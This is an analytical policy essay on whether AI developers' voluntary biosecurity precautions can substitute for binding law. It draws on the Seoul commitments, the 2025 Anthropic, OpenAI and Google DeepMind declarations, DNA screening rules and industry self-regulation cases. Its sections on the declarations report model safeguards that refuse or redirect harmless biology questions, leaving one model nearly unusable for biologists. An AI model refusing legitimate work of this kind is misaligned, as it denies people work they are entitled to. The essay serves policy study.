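# Whether Voluntary Precautions by AI Developers Can Replace Mandatory Biosecurity Rules

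## The precautions and the rules being compared

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that one of its new AI models had reached, or might be approaching, the point where it could help someone make a biological weapon. US law did not require the companies to look for that ability, disclose it or act on it, but they added protections against misuse anyway. Some people in AI policy took this as good evidence that the industry can govern itself on biological risk. Others replied that companies can drop voluntary precautions at will, and that promises by these three do not bind other developers.

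A mandatory biosecurity rule is a legal duty, with a penalty for breach, meant to keep people from obtaining or making dangerous biological agents. A voluntary precaution is anything a company does for the same purpose without being legally required to. Whether such precautions can replace rules matters to legislators because a law would add mostly paperwork if companies already reliably did what it required. Where companies fall short, nobody may notice until someone has taken advantage of the missing precaution.

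### What a model can supply and what it cannot

A general-purpose model is an AI system, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that handles questions and tasks in almost any field. The companies that train the most capable ones are called frontier developers. Their models are good at biology, and the worry is that they could help someone carry out a biological attack. Much of the information an attacker would need is already in print, but it is scattered, written for specialists, and full of gaps that a trained biologist fills from experience. A model can gather the material, explain it at the reader's level, and keep answering follow-up questions, including why an attempt failed. The concern is therefore mainly about people who intend to cause harm but lack the training to do it alone.

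Besides knowledge, they lack materials, equipment, and laboratory skills that people usually learn through trial and error. Similarly, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that a DNA sequence proposed by an AI system is a prediction until someone physically produces and tests it, and it may not work.

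These barriers are real but could weaken. The Congressional Research Service also describes autonomous laboratories, which run experiments with little or no human participation. It relays a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, that AI could design dangerous sequences that current screening tools would miss. An argument that relies on the difficulty of laboratory work therefore needs rechecking every year or so.

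Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than with other resources such as web search. A chatbot's answer can look alarming but give no uplift if the person could have found the same information in ten minutes with a search engine. Uplift also depends on the person's expertise, since an explanation that greatly improves a novice's chances may be useless to a virologist.

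Safeguards are a developer's measures against misuse or theft of a model. Some apply to conversations with the model. The developer trains it to refuse certain requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and bans accounts. Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer's filters and bans have no effect. The developer of an open-weight model has published the weights for anyone to download, and can no longer control how people use the model or recall it.

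### Two places to attach a legal duty

A legislature that wants to stop someone from making a biological weapon with an AI model's help can impose duties on the people who build models or on those who handle the physical steps. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard study of biological threats, treats the two separately. It also distinguishes biological data and specialised biological AI tools, either of which could have its own rules.

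Duties on the physical steps are older. In the United States the main one is the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates the handling of listed pathogens and toxins. According to the Congressional Research Service, the program covers only certain agents, and no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity has enforceable penalties beyond those in the program. The other obvious checkpoint is ordering DNA. Companies make DNA to order, and synthesis screening means that the seller checks what a customer has ordered and who the customer is. A federal policy of November 2026 requires recipients of federal life-science funding, as a condition of that funding, to buy only from certified sellers that screen, and it carries penalties. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the policy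 doesn't cover privately funded buyers.

Legal duties on AI developers are newer and less extensive. The European Union and California have passed laws imposing such duties, but Congress has not. The Congressional Research Service found in November 2026 that no federal legislation gave any agency broad authority to regulate AI.

A duty to screen DNA orders works whichever model the customer used, including an open-weight or stolen one. A duty on developers can work earlier, before anyone orders anything, and can reach help that never leads to an order. A developer's precautions are therefore a plausible substitute only for a duty on developers. Refusals and filters might reduce the number of dangerous orders, but they do not inspect the orders themselves. The developers seem to accept this. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an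 open letter asking for legislation to make screening compulsory, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by the Foundation for American Innovation, one of the letter's organisers.

### The Seoul commitments

The central document on the developers' side is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer is supposed to bring in stronger safeguards. A few companies had frameworks by early 2024. In May of that year, the British and South Korean governments hosted an AI summit in Seoul and got sixteen companies to promise to have one each. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.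 More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the update note on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The wording is worth some attention, because so much of the case for self-governance leans on it. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in a public archive of AI policy documents, has the full text. In the preamble the companies undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France. Eight numbered clauses follow, and the first four matter most here:

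- Clause I: assess the risks of frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- Clause II: set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how the company chose them, and give specific examples.
- Clause III: explain what measures will keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased weights.
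- Clause IV: set out what happens when a model meets or exceeds a threshold. "In the extreme", the company will not develop or deploy the model at all if it cannot keep the risks below the threshold.

In clause V, the companies promise to keep investing in these measures. In clause VI, they promise to follow the earlier clauses and to assign staff and resources to them. Clause VII commits them to public transparency, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. Clause VIII commits them to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks and checking adherence.

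Taken at face value, clause IV is a strong promise because it covers training as well as release, and a company that kept it would sometimes have to abandon a product. But the company decides whether the promise applies. It sets the threshold, with government input only "as appropriate", and goes ahead if it judges the remaining risk low enough. The preamble also lets companies change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish the change and their reasons. There is no penalty for breaking the promise, and no body is responsible for detecting breaches.

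The text also never mentions biological weapons, so each company chooses whether they count among its severe risks. It defines frontier AI as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon in 2025 can still do so in 2027, but by then it will be well behind the frontier and, on a literal reading, the promise will no longer cover it.

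The commitments also leave open what kind of threshold to use. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, while a risk threshold limits expected harm, which also depends on who has access to the model and what protections are in place. Koessler (2024) proposes using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and giving them a more direct role if estimates of AI risk become more reliable. On this view, regulators are the most legitimate people to define acceptable risk. This objection to the Seoul arrangement applies even if every signatory behaves well, because a biological attack would mostly harm people who had no say in the company's threshold.

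### The policy turn of 2025

When the companies signed at Seoul, US developers also faced a federal reporting duty. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defence, to require regular reports from companies building the most powerful models. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out harmful behaviour. Until NIST issued its testing guidance, those results had to include any tests of whether a model lowered "the barrier to entry" to biological weapons for non-state actors. As an interim measure, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological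 sequence data.

The binding order required companies to report to the government, but it did not stop a company with alarming results from releasing its model. In that respect, the voluntary promise at Seoul went further on paper.

President Trump revoked the AI order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it as item (ggg) of 78 revocations, with no reason specific to AI. Three days later, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), Trump credited American leadership in AI to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurial spirit.

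The Trump administration has acted to reduce biological risk. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), an order Trump signed on May 5, mainly targets dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible and could have serious consequences for society. The order directed agencies to end federal funding for such work in countries of concern and to suspend it at home until a new oversight policy was ready. It gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the government's framework for DNA screening and 180 days to produce a strategy for research without federal money, including a proposal for legislation if existing powers fell short. Institutions that break the terms can lose their federal funding immediately and be ineligible for new life-science grants for up to five years.

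That order does not mention AI. The two policies that followed it were both late. The July 2026 research policy does not cover purely computational work unless it involves an entity of concern, and the November 2026 screening policy places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

The third step was the AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025. The White House's official outline, *America's AI Action Plan*, lists "Invest in Biosecurity" under the pillar on diplomacy and security. The full text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), acknowledges that AI could open new routes for malicious actors to synthesise harmful pathogens. For DNA orders by federally funded institutions, the administration wanted enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". For frontier models, it wanted government evaluators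 to test for national security risks "in partnership with" the developers, and it left the decision on whether to publish a model's weights to the developer. The plan therefore rejects voluntary assurance for DNA buyers but accepts it for model developers. It does not argue for this difference, though the administration may have had a good reason, since screening is a more settled practice than model testing.

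Federal policy continued this approach in 2026. Executive Order 14409, signed that June, invites developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) stresses that participation is voluntary and that models qualify based on their cyber capabilities, with no mention of biological ones.

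Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul AI summit, also ended 2025 without binding requirements specific to developers of the most powerful models. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new Labour government said it would seek legislation to impose them, but it then postponed the bill and had still not introduced one by the end of 2025.

### The declarations of 2025

The developers' announcements therefore came at a time when Washington had dropped its one reporting duty and London had not created any. A declaration, in the sense used here, is a developer's public statement that it is treating a model as having reached, or possibly reached, a dangerous level of biological capability. The main ones in 2025 were these:

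- May 22: Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and, for the first time, activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stronger set of safeguards.
- July 17: OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having High capability, its label for a model that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat.
- August 1: Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for its own threshold on help with such weapons.

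A contributor to Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* saw such voluntary safeguards as an implicit admission that the risks are real, and argued that private companies should not be the only ones deciding what is safe enough. A reader could accept the first point and still doubt the second. If companies address the risks they admit, and keep doing so when it becomes expensive, a legislature might reasonably leave those risks to them and concentrate on DNA orders and laboratories. The question is whether precautions that developers choose, judge and can withdraw have achieved, or could achieve, what a binding duty would.

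## What a precaution must do to replace a rule

Suppose Congress required frontier developers to keep their models from helping people make biological weapons. To reduce the risk, that law would have to do five things, and a voluntary precaution can replace it only if it does them about as well. The law would have to ensure that someone finds out which models are dangerous, that their developers have safeguards that work, and that those safeguards stay in place when they become expensive. It would also have to reach every developer whose model could do the harm, and impose consequences on any that refused to comply.

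| Test | What must be true | Evidence to ask for | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone reliably finds that a model is dangerous | Results of tests from before release, in enough detail for outsiders to check, and findings from testers whom the developer does not control | Outsiders find a dangerous ability that the developer missed or kept quiet about |
| Protection | The safeguards work | Reports from independent testers who tried to defeat the safeguards, with new reports as the model changes | Testers get harmful help with modest effort, or the weights leak |
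| Persistence | The safeguards last when they are costly | What the developer did when a safeguard delayed a release or drove customers away | The developer weakens a safeguard, or the policy behind it, just as it starts to hurt |
| Coverage | Every relevant developer takes part | A list of all developers with models this capable, next to a list of those with safeguards | An attacker can switch to a comparable model that has none |
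| Consequence | Something happens when a developer refuses | A named body with the power to act, and a case in which it did | A developer declines and carries on as before |

The absence of an attack is very weak evidence that safeguards work. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.2% a year without safeguards and 0.1% with them. A decade without an attack is then about 98% likely without safeguards and 99% likely with them, so an assessor learns almost nothing from one. The questions in the table are therefore about the parts of the system, not its final result.

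A precaution that fails one of the five tests can lose more than 20% of its value. An attacker needs only one capable model without protection, so excellent filters at four developers may achieve little if a fifth developer has none. They may still help, because the unprotected model may be weaker or the attacker may not know to choose it. Persistence takes the longest of the five to judge. If a safeguard has never delayed a product or annoyed a large customer, its survival so far is weak evidence that the developer would keep it if it did.

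Laws can fail these tests too, because legislatures write exemptions and agencies run short of money. A fair comparison is therefore between a voluntary precaution and a law as officials would enforce it.

### When a company's own interests are enough

Economists have long studied a close relative of this question: when can a society rely on the threat of lawsuits to make companies careful, and when does it need safety regulation? Shavell, in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1984, named four conditions that bear on the choice:

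- who knows more about the risk, the company or the public authority;
- whether the company could pay in full for the harm it did;
- whether it would face a lawsuit for that harm at all;
- what each system costs to administer.

The comparison between lawsuits and regulation also applies to voluntary precautions. A company that isn't bound by a rule may still be careful because it fears lawsuits or damage to its reputation and business, or because its people think it is right. If the threat of lawsuits is weak, precautions have to depend more on reputation and conscience.

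Developers' knowledge of their models is probably the best argument in theory for leaving detection and protection to them. They built the models, can test them before anyone else, and see how customers use them. A regulator that knows less may demand the wrong tests, or expensive safeguards that stop nobody. But NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* (2026) points out that the developer knows what its model can do, the researcher knows what a project is for, and the laboratory controls the experiment, while nobody sees the whole. A company can also understand a danger and still have too little reason to pay for reducing it.

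However, *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008), an entry in an economics dictionary, describes the "judgment-proof problem": a company that could do more harm than it could pay for has too little reason to be careful and too much reason to continue the dangerous activity. The problem is worst for companies with few assets. This matters for whether voluntary precautions would cover every developer, because a start-up that releases a capable model may have almost nothing for a court to take.

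A lawsuit is also unlikely after an outbreak caused with a model's help, which is the situation that matters most. Families have already sued AI companies over individual deaths, and NTI notes that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle one such case. The plaintiff in that case knew which chatbot to blame. After an outbreak, investigators might never learn that the person behind it had used a model, let alone which one. The harm could also begin in one country and spread to several others, and NTI asks which country's courts would decide the case.

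Lawsuits generally cost less to administer than regulation, because nobody pays for them until harm occurs, while a regulator costs money every year. But the saving is smaller than it sounds, since Shavell's dictionary entry cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Supervising frontier developers should also cost little compared with the harm at stake, because there are few of them.

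Three of the four conditions therefore favour a rule, at least for a catastrophic attack. Shavell's 1983 paper similarly concluded that hazards to health and the environment in general ought to face direct constraints. But a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1984), found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone, because the regulator lacks knowledge and the threat of a lawsuit is too weak. The claim that voluntary precautions help is thus much easier to defend than the claim that they are enough.

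### What one safeguard is worth to its owner

Some invented numbers show how wide the gap between public and private interest can be. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $200 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points.

For society, the safeguard is worth 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year, five times its price of $200 million. Now suppose the developer can lose at most $50 billion, because at that point it is bankrupt. For the developer, the safeguard is worth only 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million a year, so a company that considered only its own finances would not buy it.

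More generally, a company in this position buys the safeguard when

reduction in risk × chance that the company has to pay × most it can lose > cost.

With these figures, a developer has a financial reason to buy the safeguard only if its chance of having to pay, multiplied by the most it can lose, exceeds $200 billion. Whether it does depends on the developer. Google and Microsoft have far more than $200 billion to lose, and a company of that size would buy the safeguard if it were sure that a disaster would ruin it. It would be less willing if it thought the disaster would probably never be traced to its model. A company with $1 trillion at stake and a one-in-ten chance of having to pay values the safeguard at $100 million, half its price. If the harm were $10 trillion, the safeguard would be worth $10 billion a year to society but no more to the company than before.

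Courts can partly correct for harm that often goes untraced. As Shavell's dictionary entry explains, if injurers pay only half the time, courts can double the damages when they do. Doubling the damages doesn't help when the company cannot pay even the original amount.

The calculation also assumes that the developer pays whenever its model causes harm. Under the more usual negligence rule, it pays only if a court finds that it took too little care, so buying the safeguard might free it from liability altogether. In that case, a safeguard that cut the yearly risk from 0.5% to 0.4% would save the company 0.005 × $50 billion = $250 million, and the company would buy it. A safeguard that cut the risk from 0.2% to 0.1% would save only $100 million, and the company would not buy it. Negligence law can therefore close the gap in some cases, provided that judges can tell what proper care would have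 been, but they have little experience with safeguards against biological misuse.

In the original example, reputation and conscience have to supply the missing $150 million a year. Reputation may well do so, because business customers, recruits and investors may prefer a developer that looks safe. They reward it every year, whether or not a disaster happens or could be traced. But if outsiders cannot tell a good safeguard from a poor one, a developer gains as much from a well-written announcement as from an effective filter, and the announcement costs less.

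Conscience can lead a company to take precautions even without a financial reason. Founders who would be horrified to have helped a mass murderer may pay for a safeguard that no customer notices, and staff may refuse to release a model without it. But conscience varies from company to company, can be lost when people leave, and is harder to act on when developers are competing. Rules therefore matter most for companies whose managers have little moral concern about the risk.

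### Synthesis screening

The suppliers of made-to-order DNA have tried voluntary biosecurity for about twenty years, longer than any AI company. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that the technology could be used for harm as well as good. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private groups then took the first steps against misuse, and by the mid-2000s they had written screening software that suppliers could choose to use. In 2009 several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and adopted a common protocol for checking orders and customers. The US health department issued guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023, but did not make it compulsory.

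Voluntary precautions worked fairly well among the companies that adopted them. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) said that many leading US biotech firms already followed the standards in a bill then before the Senate. They had done so for years at their own expense, which is fairly good evidence that companies can sustain voluntary precautions.

The scheme fell short on coverage. Suppliers that did not screen broke no law and saved money. NTI observes that the preamble to the November 2026 federal policy concedes that responsible firms have had to compete against others that skip the safeguards. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out 2030 goals for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. These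 targets do not measure current performance, but they would hardly be needed if nearly all suppliers already screened well.

The federal government tried to close the gap by attaching conditions to its life-science funding. *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, describes a framework that the White House released on April 29, 2024. The framework required researchers with such funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed it. Suppliers qualified by attesting that they screened orders and customers, kept records and reported suspicious orders, according to a forum post, *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*. The framework therefore relied largely on suppliers' own word that they complied.

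A year later, President Trump's order on biological research left the framework's status uncertain. The replacement it called for came on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline. So a government scheme can also fail to persist, and this one faltered even though the same administration wanted stronger enforcement.

The new policy is much tougher on the suppliers it reaches. NTI describes its main changes:

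- Suppliers must use screening systems that NIST has verified, and NIST will test both the systems and the suppliers by trying to get bad orders past them.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.
- Flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers keep records for at least eight years.
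- One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of coverage in *Science*, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money for so much work in so little time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that, for the many benchtop machines already in use, the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them. A future president can also change the policy, because it is an executive one, and it still leaves out buyers without federal funding.

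Only Congress can close that last gap permanently. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* on January 29, 2026. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write rules for everyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, regardless of who funds the buyer. Suppliers would have to screen orders, verify customers and undergo audits, with adversarial tests at random intervals. A supplier that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem. After that, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop the violation or to award damages of up to $500,000 from an individual and $750,000 from a company. For a large supplier, the greater threat is probably losing federally funded customers, who could buy only from suppliers that comply.

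The bill went to the Senate commerce committee and has made no visible progress since. A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on August 31 and also went to committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). In November NTI was still urging Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in its next term. Industry opposition does not explain the delay. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists industry support among the reasons binding requirements have gained ground, and congressional gridlock among the obstacles. FAI reports that leaders of US companies that make DNA also signed the open letter of June 2026. Companies that already screen have good reason to want a law, because it would impose the same cost on rivals that do not.

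The comparison with AI holds best on coverage. In both industries, a careful company bears the cost of its precautions and may lose the business it turns away to a careless rival. Open-weight models also resemble benchtop machines, because later rules for the seller do little about either once customers have it.

The comparison is weaker on detection because screening DNA is the easier task. A supplier can compare an order with a list of dangerous sequences, whereas a developer has to judge an open-ended ability from tests that it may have designed itself. If suppliers needed outside verification for the simpler task, developers probably need at least as much. AI developers may be easier to organise, however, because training a frontier model is so expensive that there are few of them.

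### Responsible Care

Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's safety programme, is a useful case because researchers could measure its effects. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry, whatever each firm's record. In October 1989 the industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained over 100 management practices. Every member had to adopt them.

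King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) describes how little the association did to enforce that duty. The codes specified what kinds of programme companies had to run, but not how far they had to cut pollution. Each company set its own targets and sent the association a yearly self-assessment signed by its chief executive. No outside party had to verify it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

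To see whether Responsible Care worked, King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which US manufacturers must report their emissions. Their data covered 3,606 chemical facilities at about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what their statistical model predicted for a plant of its size and industry, so that plants would not look bad just for being large or in a dirty industry. Responsible Care included 130 of the firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

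Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and after joining they did not clean up any faster than non-members. In the main analysis they improved more slowly. That difference lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but the estimate then relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The safe conclusion is that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement, and the evidence does not establish that it made them worse. Industry-wide toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but non-members began to improve faster after 1990 while members continued at the same pace.

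King and Lenox attribute this to opportunism. All members share the same label, so a heavily polluting firm can join to look as clean as the leaders. The researchers also offer other explanations, including that members may have reported their emissions more fully and that the programme may have helped with things the study did not measure, such as preparing for emergencies.

By 2002 the industry said it had responded by replacing its old codes with a modernised management system and adding a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later argued in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective schemes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members, and also need clear, impartial checks.

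Voluntary biosecurity precautions closely resemble the Seoul commitments, under which developers also set and judge their own targets. Signing such commitments is poor evidence of good conduct, because a careless developer has as much reason to sign as a careful one.

Frontier AI developers are few and famous, so journalists and researchers can watch each of them in a way that nobody could watch 160 chemical firms. That should make shaming more effective. But King and Lenox could identify the laggards only because a law made every plant report its emissions, members and non-members alike, and they remark that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. For AI, the nearest federal equivalent was the reporting duty that President Trump revoked. Safeguards against rare attacks are also harder to check than pollution, which happens every day and can be measured, because a safeguard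 can be useless for years before anyone finds out.

### The nuclear operators' institute

The best case for industry self-regulation comes from nuclear power. US operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. It assesses how well each member runs its plants. King and Lenox report that the political scientist Joseph Rees, in a 1994 book, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

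They also cite Rees's account of the conditions that set INPO apart from Responsible Care. INPO dealt with fewer companies. Government regulation limited economic competition between them, so an operator that spent more on safety was less likely to lose business to a cheaper rival. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, also stood behind INPO, and Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a member. The NRC then did its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

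In terms of the five tests, the industry body did much of the detection and the regulator imposed the consequence. This was a good division of labour because it used the operators' expertise without relying on them to punish one another. King and Lenox suspect that INPO worked because of those enforceable sanctions, and suggest that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" to impose them. These outsiders could be regulators, independent certifiers or the press.

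Frontier developers have some of what made INPO work. There are few of them, they understand their technology better than officials do, and they share a reputation, since an attack using one company's model would probably lead to new laws for all of them. But unlike INPO's members, they are not protected from competition and do not need a licence. A nuclear operator that defied INPO risked losing the right to run its plant, whereas no US federal agency has comparable power over AI developers. An AI version of INPO might produce excellent assessments, but it would have no regulator like the NRC to report them to.

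## What the 2025 declarations did, and the case that self-governance worked

The case for letting AI developers govern themselves depends on how they behave when no regulator compels them. The best evidence in their favour is the three declarations of 2025. In each case, the company could no longer be sure that ordinary protections were enough for its new model, so it added stronger ones and released the model.

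### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), ties each capability threshold to a set of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches the ASL-3 threshold if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in getting, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A basic STEM background means something like an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

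When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not established that the model could do this. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold to need only the company's older safeguards. Opus 4 did clearly better on some weapons-related tests, and some outside experts who tested it found it different in kind from anything they had tested before. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed the ASL-3 safeguards, so it activated them and kept testing.

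Anthropic presented this as erring on the side of caution, but it had less choice than that suggests. The RSP required stronger safeguards for any model that the company had not yet found to be sufficiently far below the threshold. This requirement is probably the policy's most valuable feature, because tests for dangerous abilities rarely give a clear answer.

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read what users type and what Claude writes, and block a narrow range of harmful material as it appears. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also reviewed conversations afterwards, paid outsiders who reported reliable ways around the protections, and gave some vetted organisations exemptions. It protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated criminals and other non-state groups. One control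 limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so stealing something as large as a frontier model would take long enough for someone to notice.

Experts told Anthropic that a weapons project would need help over a long period and through many exchanges. The company designed these ASL-3 measures to prevent that kind of help, not to block every fact that a user could find in a textbook.

Anthropic described the extra computing as "moderate" without giving a figure, and said the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions. It did not mention any delay to the launch in its announcement. The company reserved the right to remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

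### OpenAI and ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. OpenAI's threshold for High capability was that a model "could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met this threshold but would treat it as if it did.

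The reason was an accumulation of small improvements. OpenAI's earlier models were already close to High, this one was somewhat better, and OpenAI judged that several such steps together could be enough. A developer that looks only at the latest improvement can always call it minor, and may go well past a threshold without declaring that it has reached it. The seven biosecurity experts OpenAI consulted thought the model would most help people who already had laboratory experience, and that beginners would still need practical skills. A company that wanted to avoid declaring could have cited that evidence.

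OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with making weapons and to avoid detailed, usable answers on dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. It also ran all of the product's traffic through a fast classifier that picked out biology, and a slower reasoning model then checked whether an answer was safe to show. OpenAI said that it would ban users who tried to create a biological threat and might report extreme cases to the police. It was also building a programme with fewer restrictions for vetted researchers in fields such as biodefence.

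OpenAI set the checks to miss as little as possible, accepting more false alarms for users. It reported that, on a deliberately difficult set of examples, the reasoning model caught 84% of the content it was meant to stop, but only 65% of what it flagged belonged in that category. That share could be very different on everyday biology questions. Before the launch, expert testers sent OpenAI 179 submissions, 25 of which concerned needless caution about safe biology.

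### Google DeepMind and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google DeepMind's safety framework sets "critical capability levels", with a lower alert threshold to warn that a model may be approaching one. According to the company's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), a model reaches the relevant level if it can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" and this help gives that person "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" compared with someone who does not use generative AI.

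On August 1, 2025, the company reported that Deep Think had enough knowledge, in some scenarios and at some stages of an attack, to reach the alert threshold. The company needed further study to determine whether the model had reached the critical level. This was a weaker declaration than the other two, because an alert threshold is meant to be reached before the critical level.

Google DeepMind added protections without waiting for the answer. It took steps to block dangerous responses, monitored use for serious abuse, restricted abusive accounts and tested whether these measures worked. Its security for the model's weights already met the framework's standard for the critical level, so the company did not have to strengthen it in response to the finding.

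The model sometimes refused harmless requests. It also scored 9.9 percentage points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on a test of following instructions while staying safe. That test covers all subjects, however, so it does not show how much the biological safeguards contributed to the lower score.

Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) announced that Deep Think had not reached the critical level after all. Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, did not reach even the alert threshold under a revised framework that gave more weight to probable real-world harm. Google DeepMind kept its biological safeguards in place anyway. Because it had a reason to drop them, this is better evidence of commitment than the August announcement.

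### The models that followed

By 2026, Anthropic was using a new name, CB-1, for a threshold very close to the one that had led it to activate ASL-3, but limited to chemical and biological weapons. It treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, did the same for those models and listed protections much like those of 2025. The classification is not automatic for new releases. Anthropic judged that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who could not otherwise make such weapons.

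Anthropic imposed much heavier restrictions on Claude Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable is for the general public and has more safeguards. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow selection of weapons questions was enough. Models had become better at real scientific work, and the company was now also worried about well-resourced attackers. It therefore redirected most biology and chemistry requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

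Fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a redirection on any restricted subject, including biology, so most customers would hardly have noticed, but for biologists the model was close to useless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported on August 7 that a new classifier had cut biology-related redirections by about 85% in testing. Even with the new classifier, requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Business customers also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to help it detect misuse.

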